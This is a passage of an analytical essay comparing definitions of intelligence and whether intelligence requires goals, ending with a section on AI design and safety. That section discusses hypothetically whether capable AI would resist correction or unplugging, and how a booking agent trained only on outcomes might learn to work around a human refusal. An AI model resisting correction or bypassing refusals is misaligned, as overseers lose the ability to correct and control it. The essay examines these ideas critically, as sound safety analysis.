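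Wang denies that a thermostat is intelligent because it never learns, and that reason does not depend on whether he or Sutton is right about goals. He could accept that the thermostat has a goal, in his broad sense of the word, and agree with everything else Sutton writes about having goals, but still deny that achieving them is intelligence.

### Legg and the machine with enough of everything

In his commentary, Shane Legg compares Wang's definition with his own, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The two definitions have a lot in common despite the word "goals" in Legg's. Neither treats the human mind as the only model of intelligence, and both require an intelligent system to cope with situations its designers did not foresee.

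The sharpest difference is over machines with unlimited resources, such as Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. AIXI can get the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it has no intelligence under Wang's definition because it never runs short of computation.

Under Wang's definition, extra memory does not necessarily make a machine less intelligent. Suppose a hospital gives its pharmacy program a hundred times more memory, and the program can now look up how any two drugs interact instead of estimating it. Legg would expect the program's score to rise. The program would still meet Wang's condition of insufficiency, because a doctor could ask how five drugs will interact in a patient with a rare disease. Only a machine with enough knowledge and resources for anything it might ever meet would fail that condition. Nobody can build such a machine, so the disagreement over AIXI is less important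 than it looks.

The disagreement over success has more practical effect. Wang counts a failed attempt to adapt as adaptation, which could seem to let in hopeless learners, but he also judges a response by how well it fits the system's experience. Suppose a program studies ten years of weather records and concludes that rainfall depends on the number of letters in the month's name. The program would meet a definition that required only an attempt to learn from experience. It would score low on Legg and Hutter's measure because its forecasts would earn little reward. Wang could fault it before it made any forecasts, because the weather records would contradict its rule.

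These standards lead to different judgments when the world changes without warning, as it did for the gardener who lost beans to a freak frost. Wang's standard is fairer to the gardener. An employer choosing between two gardeners would probably also want to know their results, since results over many years are easier to check than the quality of a gardener's reasoning.

### Goals inside the system

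Gianluca Baldassarre and Giovanni Granato think the core of general intelligence is the goal-directed manipulation of internal representations. A representation is something in a brain or a machine that stands for an object, an action or a state of the world. For example, someone who has to get a sofa through a narrow doorway can imagine turning it before lifting it. The goal of getting the sofa into the next room determines which imagined positions are worth trying and which one to keep.

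Granato and Baldassarre (2019), in *A Neurocomputational Account of Flexible Goal-directed Cognition and Consciousness*, develop a theory of how people do this. They propose that conscious states support the manipulation of representations to fit a person's goal more closely. This gives the person new knowledge, which makes it possible to deal with new situations and goals. The person moving the sofa may never have seen this doorway, but by the time they lift the sofa they know that it has to go through on its end.

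This account explains how a system with insufficient knowledge can get the knowledge it needs, which Wang's definition leaves open. Trying things out in the world is slow and sometimes dangerous. Rearranging what the system already knows is quicker, and a goal can direct the search. But a question could direct it too, as with the argument from limited resources.

Wang's complaint that definitions by cognitive function split up the field has less force against Baldassarre and Granato, who propose one central process rather than a list of functions. Wang could still reply that manipulating representations is one way a system adapts, and that the definition should name adaptation. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, gives this reply some support. He characterises intelligence by behaviour and argues that the capacity to manipulate internal representations underlies only some forms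 of intelligence.

Baldassarre and Granato's position also conflicts with Sutton's. If a goal has to guide the manipulation of representations, it must have some effect inside the system, and an observer can't show that it exists just by finding it convenient to mention. A simple thermostat would not qualify, because it does not manipulate a representation of a warmer room.

Peter Lindes's commentary, "Intelligence and Agency", argues from agency, the capacity to act in the world. Agency leads easily to goals, because an agent needs some basis for choosing between actions, but less easily to goals of the agent's own. A courier working through a dispatcher's list, for example, picks the route and decides when to give up on an address, all for someone else's purposes. Wang has little reason to object to agency itself, because NARS chooses its own actions. People who think that prediction alone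 can be intelligent are the most likely to object to Lindes.

### Bees and composers

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accept most of Wang's definition but want it to give more weight to success at tasks. They agree with him that success alone does not make a system intelligent. They use the term "Resilient Idiot" for a creature such as a nematode worm or a shellfish fixed to a rock, which does well because its needs are simple and its surroundings hardly change. But they think Wang's definition may leave out two kinds of system that people would call intelligent.

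Crosby and Shevlin describe two kinds of agent. The "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely lacks anything it needs. A bee, for example, navigates by landmarks and the sun's position. It can use the polarisation of light on overcast days, and it also tracks its speed and direction. If one method fails, another usually works. The other kind is the "Fragile Genius", such as a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but cannot reliably find food or clothes. Crosby and Shevlin think most people are Fragile Geniuses, because they would struggle to feed or shelter themselves without their culture's technology and knowledge.

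The composer is a fairly weak counterexample. Nobody has an algorithm for writing a great symphony, so the composer works with insufficient knowledge and apparently copes very well. Wang's definition does not require success at everything. The bee is harder to assess. Wang would probably call its inherited navigation methods instinct, because evolution produced them, but a bee also learns new landmarks during its life, and that learning would count as intelligence.

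Crosby and Shevlin anticipate a reply of this kind. They note that Wang allows for some easy tasks, but think there could be a Resilient Expert with ample knowledge and resources in every domain. One example would be a ship's engineer who has learned every fault an engine can develop. By Wang's definition, the engineer needed intelligence to acquire this skill but does not exercise intelligence when using it. Most people would find that odd, although they might agree that an apprentice working out an unfamiliar fault needs more intelligence than the engineer who recognises it.

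Their amendment adds a standard of success, but it doesn't require the system to have goals of its own. It also needs someone to judge which tasks count. They describe the Fragile Genius as specialising in "some particularly impressive or complex goal". Researchers can try to measure a goal's complexity, but whether it is impressive depends on the observer.

Crosby and Shevlin also think their amendment would bring the definition closer to deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward. Wang had objected that many learning algorithms aim at optimal solutions, which a system with insufficient knowledge and resources cannot guarantee. Crosby and Shevlin reply that the proofs behind these algorithms rely on assumptions that rarely hold in practice, for example that the system can observe everything relevant about its surroundings. Some researchers in the field were also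 working on lifelong learning, although networks trained on something new sometimes forgot everything they had learned before. A system can therefore have a reward to maximise and still have to adapt roughly as Wang describes.

### Does intelligence depend on who is looking?

In Sutton's view, a thermostat has a goal for the homeowner but not for the repairer. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as he defines it, then the same thermostat oddly has a little intelligence for the homeowner and none for the repairer.

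His chess example suggests that this happens less with more complicated systems. A weak player does best to assume that the program wants to checkmate them. The programmer may do better by thinking about the code, though Sutton notes that this works only if the program does not search very deep. Once it searches far enough ahead, the programmer cannot follow the calculation and has to assume that it is trying to win. Making the program search deeper would therefore give it a goal in the programmer's eyes, which seems reasonable. But the programmer could also give it a goal by forgetting how the code works, and that seems unreasonable.

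This account plausibly explains the "AI effect" that Thórisson described, in which people stop calling familiar software AI. As engineers come to understand how a program works, they have less use for describing it by its goals. The account is less attractive as an explanation of intelligence itself, because the program has not changed.

Dennett's own view avoids some of this difficulty. He thought people are free to choose a stance, but that whether its predictions come true is a matter of fact. He also argued that observers who could predict human beings by physics alone would still be missing a real pattern. Suppose a woman wants to catch the 5:15 train. If the bus is late she takes a taxi, and if there is no taxi she runs. Someone who knew everything about her brain might predict each movement correctly without noticing that all three routes end at the same platform. The pattern exists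 whether or not anyone uses it, and James saw the same pattern in the frog.

Dependence on an observer is not always a defect. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not, in ordinary amounts, to people, and both are matters of fact. Whether a particular homeowner can predict the temperature better from the thermostat's goal than from its wiring is also a matter of fact. But Sutton's definition does not specify the observer. This blurs the definition's boundary by Carnap's standards and gives builders poor guidance. A manufacturer could make its thermostats more goal-directed, from the customer's point of view, by locking the cases so that customers couldn't see the wiring.

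A more serious problem is that observers may agree that a system has a goal but disagree about what it is. When a father loses to his small daughter at chess, his moves are terrible if his goal is to win and very good if it is to keep her interested in the game. Any definition that scores a system by its success at its own goals needs a way to decide which goal the system has, and the score may depend more on that decision than on anything the system does.

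Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the observer problem because the environment supplies the reward, so nobody has to work out what the agent wants. The problem therefore mainly affects definitions that rely on a system's own goals rather than an external standard.

Wang's definition leaves out goals but still faces part of the problem, because he describes adaptation as an attempt, and an observer may have to guess what a system is attempting. NARS's designers can read its tasks from its memory, but they can only watch an animal. A crow that keeps returning to an empty bin may have failed to learn that it contains no food, or it may have learned that the bin offers shelter from the wind.

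## Definitions without given goals, 2014 to 2026

Wang keeps goals out of his definition, but NARS still gets its first goals from somebody else. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, asked how a machine that starts with no goals could acquire them. Robot designers usually settle this themselves. For a reaching arm, they decide both that the position of the hand is what matters and how the arm picks its target.

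Rolf and Asada define a goal as a set of states of the world that an agent desires to achieve through its own action. States that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the room's temperature while the agent reaches for an object, belong to the same goal. A wish for sunny weather does not qualify, because no action can bring it about. General improvement does not qualify either, because it specifies no value to reach. By this standard, Legg and Hutter's agent, which tries to get as much reward as it can, has no goal.

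What could teach a system to tell goals from everything else? A teacher could label them, but then they would come from outside. Regularities in what the system perceives cannot show that one state is better than another. That leaves reward, so Rolf and Asada treat goals as summaries of what an agent finds rewarding:

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e_c(c) + e_a(a)

- r is the reward, c is the context the agent perceives, and a is its action.
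- h(c) is the goal that the agent reads from the context.
- f(a) is the outcome of the action, described in the same terms as the goal so that the agent can compare them.
- e_c and e_a are adjustments that depend only on the context or only on the action.

Suppose a cup stands 30 centimetres along a shelf and both adjustments are zero. A reach that ends at 28 centimetres gets a reward of −4, and one that ends at 25 gets −25. An agent that sees only the rewards can infer that they depend on the position of the cup relative to its hand. Rolf and Asada prove that any reward function can be rewritten in this form. In one of their experiments, the reward depended on how much things stood out visually, not on reaching. The system still learned to represent objects as goals, detect its own hand, and reach.

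This explains how goals could form without anyone listing them, but somebody still chose to reward what stands out. The proof does not by itself show that a system has goals if even a random reward function can be rewritten in terms of them. The reaching experiment is better evidence, because the system used the goals it had learned to choose its actions.

### Goals that form along with the agent

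Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, also want to define intelligence without a given reward. They object that Legg and Hutter's definition applies only after somebody has separated the agent from its environment, given the agent its abilities and decided what counts as success. They think general intelligence begins earlier, when an agent forms or identifies the problem to be solved.

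For example, a town whose streets keep flooding might ask two engineers for wider drains. One designs them well, while the other notices that the flooding began when the town paved a meadow uphill and proposes removing the paving. A test that scored only drain design would give the second engineer no credit. One could reply that she has merely derived a new goal from the town's wish to stay dry, whereas Weinbaum and Veitas need cases in which no such wish comes first.

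They also argue that no given goal could represent the most general intelligence, because any particular goal makes the intelligence partial. A "universal goal" that covered every possible goal would be absurd, because pursuing some goals would work against others. For example, a chess player cannot try to both win and lose the same game.

This rules out an all-purpose goal, but Legg and Hutter do not need one. In their measure, chess played to win and chess played to lose are separate environments, and an agent earns credit in each. The complaint about starting too late is stronger, because an agent earns no credit under their formula or Goertzel's for working out which goal to pursue.

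Weinbaum and Veitas base their definition of intelligence on the process by which agents come into being, rather than on an agent that achieves goals. They take the idea from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who called this process individuation. Their example is an argument between two people who have to act together.

1. The two disagree about what to do, so each is a problem for the other. Weinbaum and Veitas call this incompatibility.
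2. Each wants to persuade the other, and this tension keeps the argument going. The situation is metastable, meaning that it holds together for now but one remark could change it.
3. Each exchange alters what can happen next. If they agree on one point, the agreement becomes a structure that later exchanges build on, and those exchanges may change it again. Weinbaum and Veitas compare this to a program that rewrites its own code as it runs.
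4. Some patterns start to repeat. The pair now has shared positions and counts as an individual in its own right, though the remaining disagreements may still transform it or break it up.

Nobody chose the pair's shared positions beforehand, and Weinbaum and Veitas say that nobody could have deduced them. Any goals among these positions are emergent. The resulting individual is a solution to a problem that nobody had formulated, and an observer can only infer the problem from the solution.

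Weinbaum and Veitas's main example is evolution, which they think deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else does. Wang and Thórisson both treat evolution as a case that a good definition must exclude. Weinbaum and Veitas also attribute limited intelligence to galaxies, rivers and weather systems, and they accept that nobody can ever speak clearly about their concept. Their concept does badly on two of Carnap's requirements, closeness to common usage and a sharp boundary. However, they offer it only as a complement to the usual definition.

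Weinbaum and Veitas's example of an argument brings goals back into their account, since the argument continues only because each person wants to persuade the other. They could leave out that desire, because they count any difference in energy that drives change as a tension. A river cutting its bed would then be an equally good example. But one river reaches the sea and another dries up in a desert, and both have settled into a course. Calling either course a solution requires a reason to prefer it to the alternatives, which physics does not provide.

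### Tasks in place of goals

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, objects to judging an AI by its software alone. Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, which determines whether the behaviour succeeds. The environment includes the developer, whose standards may be strict. A change in f₂ or f₃ can turn success into failure while the software stays the same, so a claim about success based only on f₁ is pointless. Hibbard's result about reference machines is a special case of this.

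Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. His alternative comes from enactivism, which holds that mind, body and environment are inseparable. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) gives the example of someone solving a mathematical problem with pen and paper, who is thinking partly with the pen and paper.

On this view, a body already implies certain goals, and body, environment and goals together make up a task. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and some more.

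| Robot | Tasks it completes |
|---|---|
| A | Washing plates, washing glasses, scrubbing pans |
| B | Washing plates, washing glasses |
| C | Washing plates, ironing shirts |

A is more adaptable than B, because A's set contains everything in B's set and also the pans. Neither A nor C is more adaptable than the other, since A cannot iron and C cannot wash glasses. Legg and Hutter's formula would rank A and C by weighting each task, so the ranking would depend on the weights. Comparing sets needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked. It does not rank a person against a bee, for example, because the person can do far more but cannot steer by polarised light without an instrument.

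The formal version of the theory defines what completing a task involves. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) defines a task as a set of possible inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. A policy is a constraint on how to respond, and it is correct if it allows exactly the acceptable outputs for those inputs. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) points out that an incorrect policy can still produce a correct output. For example, a robot that washes everything at random temperatures will sometimes clean a glass without cracking it.

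Learning means choosing a policy on a small task that also works on a larger one. Suppose a robot has watched someone wash dirty plates and cups. "Wash whatever is dirty" and "wash only plates and cups" both fit what it saw, but only the first still works when the larger task includes dirty glasses. Bennett advises choosing the loosest constraint that meets the requirements. This does not guarantee success, since a robot that washed whatever was dirty might ruin a leather bag.

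In this theory, goals return as the set of acceptable outputs, and Bennett lists them among the parts of a task. But he rejects the idea that a goal is a separate part that could be changed while the intelligence stayed the same. He also thinks that Wang's definition already implies an ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments. If so, the choice between adaptation and achievement matters less than either side supposes, though the case of the gardener who adapted sensibly but lost the beans would still need explaining.

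Bennett also treats the purpose of a system as "what it does". Taken literally, this would make failure impossible, because a robot that broke one glass in every load would have the purpose of doing so. Failure requires a separate standard, which in his formula comes from the environment. If the robot moves to a stricter household, it becomes part of a different system with a different purpose. This is consistent, but an engineer who wants to know whether the robot has improved will probably have to hold the household's standard fixed, which amounts to giving the robot a goal.

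### Prediction and its benefits

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) introduces the view that intelligence consists in predicting and correcting predictions. It illustrates the view with a story like that of a student who leaves home half an hour before class, expecting a thirty-minute walk, and starts to run when she is only halfway there after twenty minutes. The view draws on the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who holds that the brain mainly works to predict its surroundings and reduce its prediction errors.

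Supporters say that prediction explains how an agent achieves a goal, which goal-based definitions leave out. An agent that could not foresee the results of its actions would be choosing at random. Chen reports that Gamez goes further and equates an AI system's predictive ability with its ability to achieve goals. This works if the system has a single goal and its output is the prediction, as with a program that forecasts tomorrow's rain. Chen doubts that it works for a system that has several goals or creates new ones.

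Goals have no role in a purely predictive definition of intelligence. They matter only when an agent uses its predictions. Chen thinks this leaves too much out. The student's forecast explains how she knows she will be late, but not why she runs. Two people who foresee rain are equally intelligent by this definition, even if only one takes an umbrella. A weather forecaster and an equally accurate weather program are also equally intelligent, but Chen assumes most people would not call the program intelligent.

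The umbrella example is weaker than it looks, because the person without one may not mind getting wet. If so, both people predicted well and acted sensibly. An observer has to know what each person wanted before saying that one behaved less intelligently, which supports keeping prediction and goals separate.

Perhaps the goal is to reduce prediction error. Chen reports a suggestion by Tjøstheim and Stephens that an organism can treat error as a negative reward. But an animal that wanted only to avoid errors could shut itself in a dark, silent room, where it would soon predict everything correctly and then starve. A common answer is that animals also predict that they will be warm and fed, and staying in the room would make those predictions false. This answer saves the theory by restating the animal's goals as predictions. These predictions still function as goals, because a hungry animal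 that "predicts" a meal goes out and finds one instead of revising the prediction to fit the evidence, as it would an ordinary forecast.

Chen's own proposal defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction", which reintroduces goals more openly. He divides prediction into spontaneous and reactive kinds. Spontaneous prediction needs no trigger, takes longer and changes with feedback, as when someone plans a route through a city. Reactive prediction is a quick response to an event, such as jumping clear of a truck. He thinks current AI systems are good mainly at reactive prediction.

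Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability", and it also has two parts. An agent must think of actions open to it and judge how good its situation is. Without the second requirement, Chen says, even viruses, bacteria and plants might count as intelligent. The agent must also be motivated to gain something, although the benefit may go to its family or its country. An idle language model might predict very well, but it would not meet this definition because it gains nothing from its predictions.

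So Chen begins with prediction and ends with a version of the definitional claim. He recognizes that judgments of intelligence then depend on what the observer believes. When an animal licks a wound, for example, whether observers call the act intelligent depends on whether they think licking heals the wound or spreads infection. Chen accepts this because he thinks our ordinary idea of intelligence already depends on beliefs and desires. But he wanted a definition that would allow fair comparisons between people and machines, and such comparisons are difficult if observers must first agree about who benefits.

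Chen's definition also conflicts with one of his examples. He says we would call someone highly intelligent for thinking of many possible actions, even if their predictions were inaccurate. But the definition requires accurate prediction and counts only benefits that come from it. An inventor who had a hundred ideas but couldn't predict which would work might be creative, but she would not be very intelligent by Chen's definition.

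### Can prediction stand alone?

Ma and Narayanan answer the predictive view by checking it against five established definitions, and conclude that prediction alone satisfies none of them.

| Source of the definition | What it asks for | Where Ma and Narayanan find motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals in many environments | Setting the goal |
| Chollet | Turning experience into new skills efficiently | Knowing which states are useful |
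| Gottfredson | Reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning | Planning and problem-solving, which aim at something |
| Neisser and others | Understanding, adapting, learning, reasoning and overcoming obstacles | Overcoming obstacles |
| Wechsler | Acting purposefully, thinking rationally and dealing with the environment | Acting purposefully |

Two of the five definitions, Legg and Hutter's and Wechsler's, explicitly mention goals or purpose, so prediction does not satisfy them. The other three don't, but a system that only predicts may not satisfy them either, because it does not obviously plan or overcome obstacles. This is decent evidence that a purely predictive definition departs from what psychologists have meant by intelligence.

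Ma and Narayanan's argument is weaker evidence that intelligence requires motivation. They mostly argue that a system with their four properties would satisfy each of the five definitions, which shows that the properties are sufficient but not that each is necessary. For example, a predictor might fail Chollet's definition because it does not learn new skills, but one could add learning without adding motivation. Someone who defines intelligence as prediction also disagrees with these five definitions, so appealing to them will not change that person's mind.

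Pfister (2025), in *A Representationalist, Functionalist and Naturalistic Conception of Intelligence*, argues that predictions have no value without goals. He defines intelligence as the ability to create new skills that achieve goals under conditions the agent has not met before. Prediction is essential to this ability because the agent has to work out how an action would affect its goal without performing it. But Pfister judges an agent's model of the world by its viability, meaning how far it helps the agent achieve its goals, rather than by its truth.

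His simplest example is the water flea, which swims towards green light and finds algae to eat there. Green light means food to the flea because following it helps the flea feed. The flea would do no better with a true theory of light. People also rely on simplified ideas about how a thrown object moves, which ignore many factors but are good enough for catching it.

Pfister explains well why an agent represents some things and not others, but his claim that a representation has no value without a goal is harder to accept. Physicists can score a model of the planets by comparing its forecasts with the sky, regardless of how anyone wants to use them. Pfister could reply that accurate forecasting is then a goal, but it is the physicists' goal, not the model's. In his account, too, the creator of an AI agent specifies its goals. And if a model is valuable for what it could help to achieve, it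 can be valuable while nobody is using it, like a map of a mountain that its owner has not yet decided to climb. These points support defining intelligence by the ability to serve goals more than by the possession of them.

### Examples of right action

Another proposal replaces the final goal with examples. Under this definition, an intelligent system follows earlier examples of doing the right thing when it faces a new situation. The proposal is modelled on common-law courts, which decide new cases largely by following earlier ones. An image classifier does something similar when it labels new handwritten digits the way people labelled the digits in its training data.

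The formal version treats the examples as a sequence and uses Solomonoff induction to estimate how likely each possible course of action is to come next. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the sequence and gives more weight to shorter ones. A course of action that is more likely to come next is more likely to be right. For living things, the examples come from their own experience and their ancestors' history. That history leaves out mistakes that killed creatures before they could reproduce, because those creatures had no descendants.

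One attraction is that such a system has no reason to pursue anything regardless of the consequences. Suppose a bakery gives its software the goal of selling as much bread as possible. The software might spend all the bakery's savings on advertisements. Software that imitated well-run bakeries would avoid this, because they rarely do it. The proposal still allows parts of a system to pursue goals, as long as something else decides when they should.

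But somebody or something has to pick the examples. A language model's training text contains insults and bad arithmetic as well as kindness and proofs, with no labels to tell them apart. If survival determines which examples are used, then survival is the standard. A designer who picks them is also using a standard, even if nobody has written it down.

The system also has to work out what counts as doing "the same thing". Suppose a kitchen robot has twenty examples of someone washing dishes in hot water, and its next item is a wooden chopping board that hot water would warp. It could repeat the method and ruin the board, or notice that every dish in the examples ended up clean and undamaged, and wipe the board with a cloth. The second response is better, and to find it the robot has to infer what the washing was for. Solomonoff induction doesn't remove this difficulty, because which continuation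 is simplest depends on the reference machine, just as the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula do.

### Goals without givens

One can hold that intelligence requires goals but that nobody has to supply them. In *On the construction of artificial general intelligence*, Prudkov (2025) treats intelligence as a characteristic of goal-directed agents that reflects how efficiently they act and achieve goals. An agent can achieve a goal only if its means match the goal, and Prudkov classifies agents by how this match comes about.

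| | Goals and means built together | Goals and means built separately |
|---|---|---|
| Innate | Most animal behaviour; neural networks trained on a fixed objective | Unworkable, because nothing makes them match and neither can change |
| Learned or arbitrary | Human beings, according to Prudkov | Early symbolic programs |

Early symbolic programs could take almost any goal, but they had to search for the means. This soon becomes impractical because the number of possible action sequences grows so fast. Animals avoid the search but are less flexible. Prudkov thinks that people avoid it because a goal comes to mind together with a way of achieving it. A hungry person thinks of a few shops, how to get to them and what they charge. She may overlook the cheapest shop, because the mind builds whichever combination of goal and means takes the least effort to build. This would also explain why people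 make mistakes on easy problems.

An obvious objection is that people often want things they have no idea how to get. Prudkov gives the example of wanting to be a winged dragon that roams between the stars, and replies that even this daydream requires the person to select information about dragons from everything else they know. This uses the word "means" very loosely, since selecting information about dragons doesn't help anyone become one.

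The experimental support is also thin. Prudkov and Rodina told participants about the supposed mechanism and asked them to violate it while performing an action. As the researchers expected, participants violated it at one level of the action but not at another. Prudkov concludes that they had not really violated the mechanism, which had only produced unusual results in unusual conditions. Given this interpretation, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the mechanism.

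Prudkov agrees with Weinbaum and Veitas that a general intelligence should not start with a fixed goal. The proposed machine has no basic goals built in, and forms them by changing its own structure using as few resources as possible while a tutor exposes it to harder and harder situations. But the design also includes innate reward and punishment, comparable to an infant's pleasure and pain, and the tutor corrects the machine's actions. Prudkov says that the rewards and punishments don't determine what the machine does in general. This is plausible, since infants don't simply seek pleasure, but the rewards and punishments still make some states better than others for the machine from the start.

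Prudkov's demonstration is much simpler than the proposed machine. A simulated organism moves around a field of coloured objects that attract or repel it, and sometimes they pull it in so many directions that it cannot move. It gets free by changing its structure. An observer could fairly say that it has formed the goal of escaping, which nobody programmed. However, the programmer did supply its responses to the colours, and without them it could not have been trapped.

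## What the choice means for design and safety, 2012 to 2026

Anyone who builds a machine has to decide where its goals will come from. This decision matters more if high intelligence does not reliably bring good goals with it, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, one machine might want to cure malaria, while another, equally intelligent, might want to count the grains of sand on a beach.

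### Swapping one goal for another

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Bostrom's colleague Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis because he thinks the original is false if taken literally. For example, an agent that wants to become much less efficient will not stay efficient for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is will get little done. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are cripplingly complicated. He claims that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other final goal, but not that an agent could move freely from one goal to another.

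Armstrong's argument for the orthogonality thesis starts with AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises whatever reward it receives. If someone replaces a reward for curing malaria with a reward for counting sand, the rest of AIXI stays the same. Nobody can build AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking it to design a machine that could exist and would pursue the same goal. If AIXI could succeed, such a machine is possible. Someone who denies the thesis has to name a goal for which no designer could build a machine, not even a highly motivated human society with a million years to work on it. The argument is about what could exist, though, and Armstrong accepts that real teams will aim at a small range of goals. For them, he thinks, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

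Armstrong's orthogonality thesis depends on how he defines intelligence. He would prefer the word "efficiency", and he cites Wang for the idea of solving problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. But his own test is whether an agent achieves its goals in varied situations, which assumes that it has some. This makes ability separate from the final goal, so either can change while the other stays fixed. If intelligence were defined to include having sensible goals, a machine whose goal is to count sand would not be intelligent, and the thesis would be false. Armstrong could then stop using the word "intelligence" and keep his warning, because the machine would still be extremely good at getting sand.

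The drift of derived goals in Wang's NARS is consistent with Armstrong's thesis, since he makes no claim about how goals change over time. If anything, it supports the thesis, because two equally capable systems with different histories could end up with different goals. But it also makes the thesis harder to use, because once a derived goal has outlasted the goal it came from, it is hard to tell whether it has become a final goal.

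The orthogonality thesis is harder to defend if goals and ability are inseparable, as they are in Bennett's theory. In that case, "the same intelligence with a different goal" does not describe anything, and intelligence and goals cannot be plotted on separate axes. The warning about highly capable systems still holds, because a system that can complete a great many tasks may complete harmful ones.

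### One extra word

Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, separate intelligence from a different property, which they call general agency. An agent has it to the extent that it can act in a diverse set of situations. A thermostat has hardly any, and a dog has a fair amount. Their argument that intelligence does not bring general agency runs roughly as follows:

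1. An agent acts because it has a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.
2. Intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve *its* goals in a wide range of environments. An agent whose desires all concern one domain can therefore be superintelligent with regard to those desires.
3. Desires can only be reinforced from within, so an agent whose desires are confined to one domain cannot acquire desires relevant to others.
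4. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, therefore cannot grow into a general agent, however well it plays.

The second step relies on a misquotation. Legg and Hutter wrote about an agent's ability to achieve "goals", not "its goals", and an agent with one specialised skill does badly on their measure. Adding "its" makes the standard far too easy to meet. A paperweight with the goal of staying where it is would achieve it almost everywhere, without memory or planning. It would outdo any human, because humans eventually have to move to eat. Calling the paperweight superintelligent adds nothing to saying that it is good at staying put.

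The third step does not easily explain an agent's first desire, which cannot have come from an earlier one. Agents can derive new goals from old ones, but they can also acquire goals when something changes the agents themselves. When developers train a network to play the video game StarCraft, they start with random numbers that encode no goal, and training turns the network into a program that plays to win. Further training on more varied tasks could produce goals from other domains in the same way.

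Jebari and Lundborg might answer that the network and its training procedure together made up a general agent from the start. That stretches the term "general agent" a long way, since the procedure adjusts numbers without understanding the task, much as natural selection keeps variations. It also makes the conclusion depend on where one draws the agent's boundary. AlphaZero will probably not start trading shares if its developers leave it alone, but that is little evidence about systems that developers keep training. Jebari and Lundborg are still right that great skill in one domain does not amount to general agency, as the fixed chess program shows.

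### From "intelligent" to "will resist correction"

A common worry about advanced AI is that it is intelligent, so it has goals, and will therefore resist correction. Both inferences need support beyond a definition of intelligence.

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's own goals implies that every intelligent machine has goals, but it also changes what counts as evidence of intelligence. Suppose "sailor" meant someone who navigates well and owns a boat. Every sailor would then own a boat, but passing a navigation exam would no longer prove that someone is a sailor. Similarly, a machine that writes proofs and passes medical exams has shown ability, but we would still have to find out whether it has goals of its own, and the definition makes that question easier to overlook.

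The second inference fails for many things that have goals in some sense, such as thermostats, which do not resist being unplugged. To resist correction, a machine has to recognise that correction is coming, expect it to interfere with a goal, and have some means of preventing it. It must also lack any other goal or constraint that outweighs the reason to resist. A robot whose code simply makes it twitch may look identical for weeks to one that tries to twitch as many times as possible before it breaks. Only the second has a reason to keep people away from its plug, and only if it knows that being unplugged would stop it from twitching.

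Omohundro expects almost any goal to lead an advanced system to protect itself, which would give it a reason to resist correction. But Wang's reply that other goals usually restrain a goal like self-protection also applies here, and Armstrong points out that an agent would stop accumulating power if it found a better way to achieve its final goal.

Other writers have tried to show mathematically that any sufficiently capable machine will pursue a goal. They rely on theorems about choice, which show that an agent behaves as if it were maximising some quantity, called utility, if its preferences avoid certain traps. For example, if an agent will pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and another to swap the plum for the apple, a trader can repeat the cycle and keep taking its money. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Coherence arguments do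 not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behaviour can be described as maximising utility. Even a robot that only twitches is maximising a utility that gives the highest score to histories in which it twitches at exactly those moments. The theorems are correct, but they do not imply that the robot will try to stop anyone from unplugging it.

In *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* (2019), Shah found economic reasons for expecting goal-directed machines more convincing. People want things done, and building a machine that pursues goals is an obvious way to do them. On this view, people will probably choose to build goals into machines, but they could choose not to.

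Developers may produce goal-directed agents without deliberately choosing to. Soares's claim that the ability to solve long tasks goes with wanting things depends on how developers train agents, not on any definition of intelligence. Suppose developers train an agent to book conference halls and reward it only when it has a booking. Sometimes the website is down, the hall is full, or the form rejects the date, so an agent that repeats a fixed sequence of steps usually fails. Training strengthens whatever behavior got past the obstacles, and after thousands of varied tasks the agent behaves like William James's frog, keeping the same end and changing the means. It will behave this way whether or not people agree that it "really" wants the hall.

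This is a good argument for expecting goal-directed behaviour, but a weaker one for expecting resistance. If the reward counts only bookings, and the obstacle is sometimes a manager who says no, training may teach the agent to work around a refusal as it would a broken web form. But developers can also penalise the agent for ignoring refusals, and the outcome then depends on how well that training carries over to new situations.

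### Whose objectives?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the field went wrong by borrowing its definition of intelligence from human beings. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes the usual reasoning that people are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, so machines are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve theirs. But people have to give machines their objectives, and people are bad at writing down everything they care about. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then he could not eat. A more capable machine does more damage when its goal is slightly wrong.

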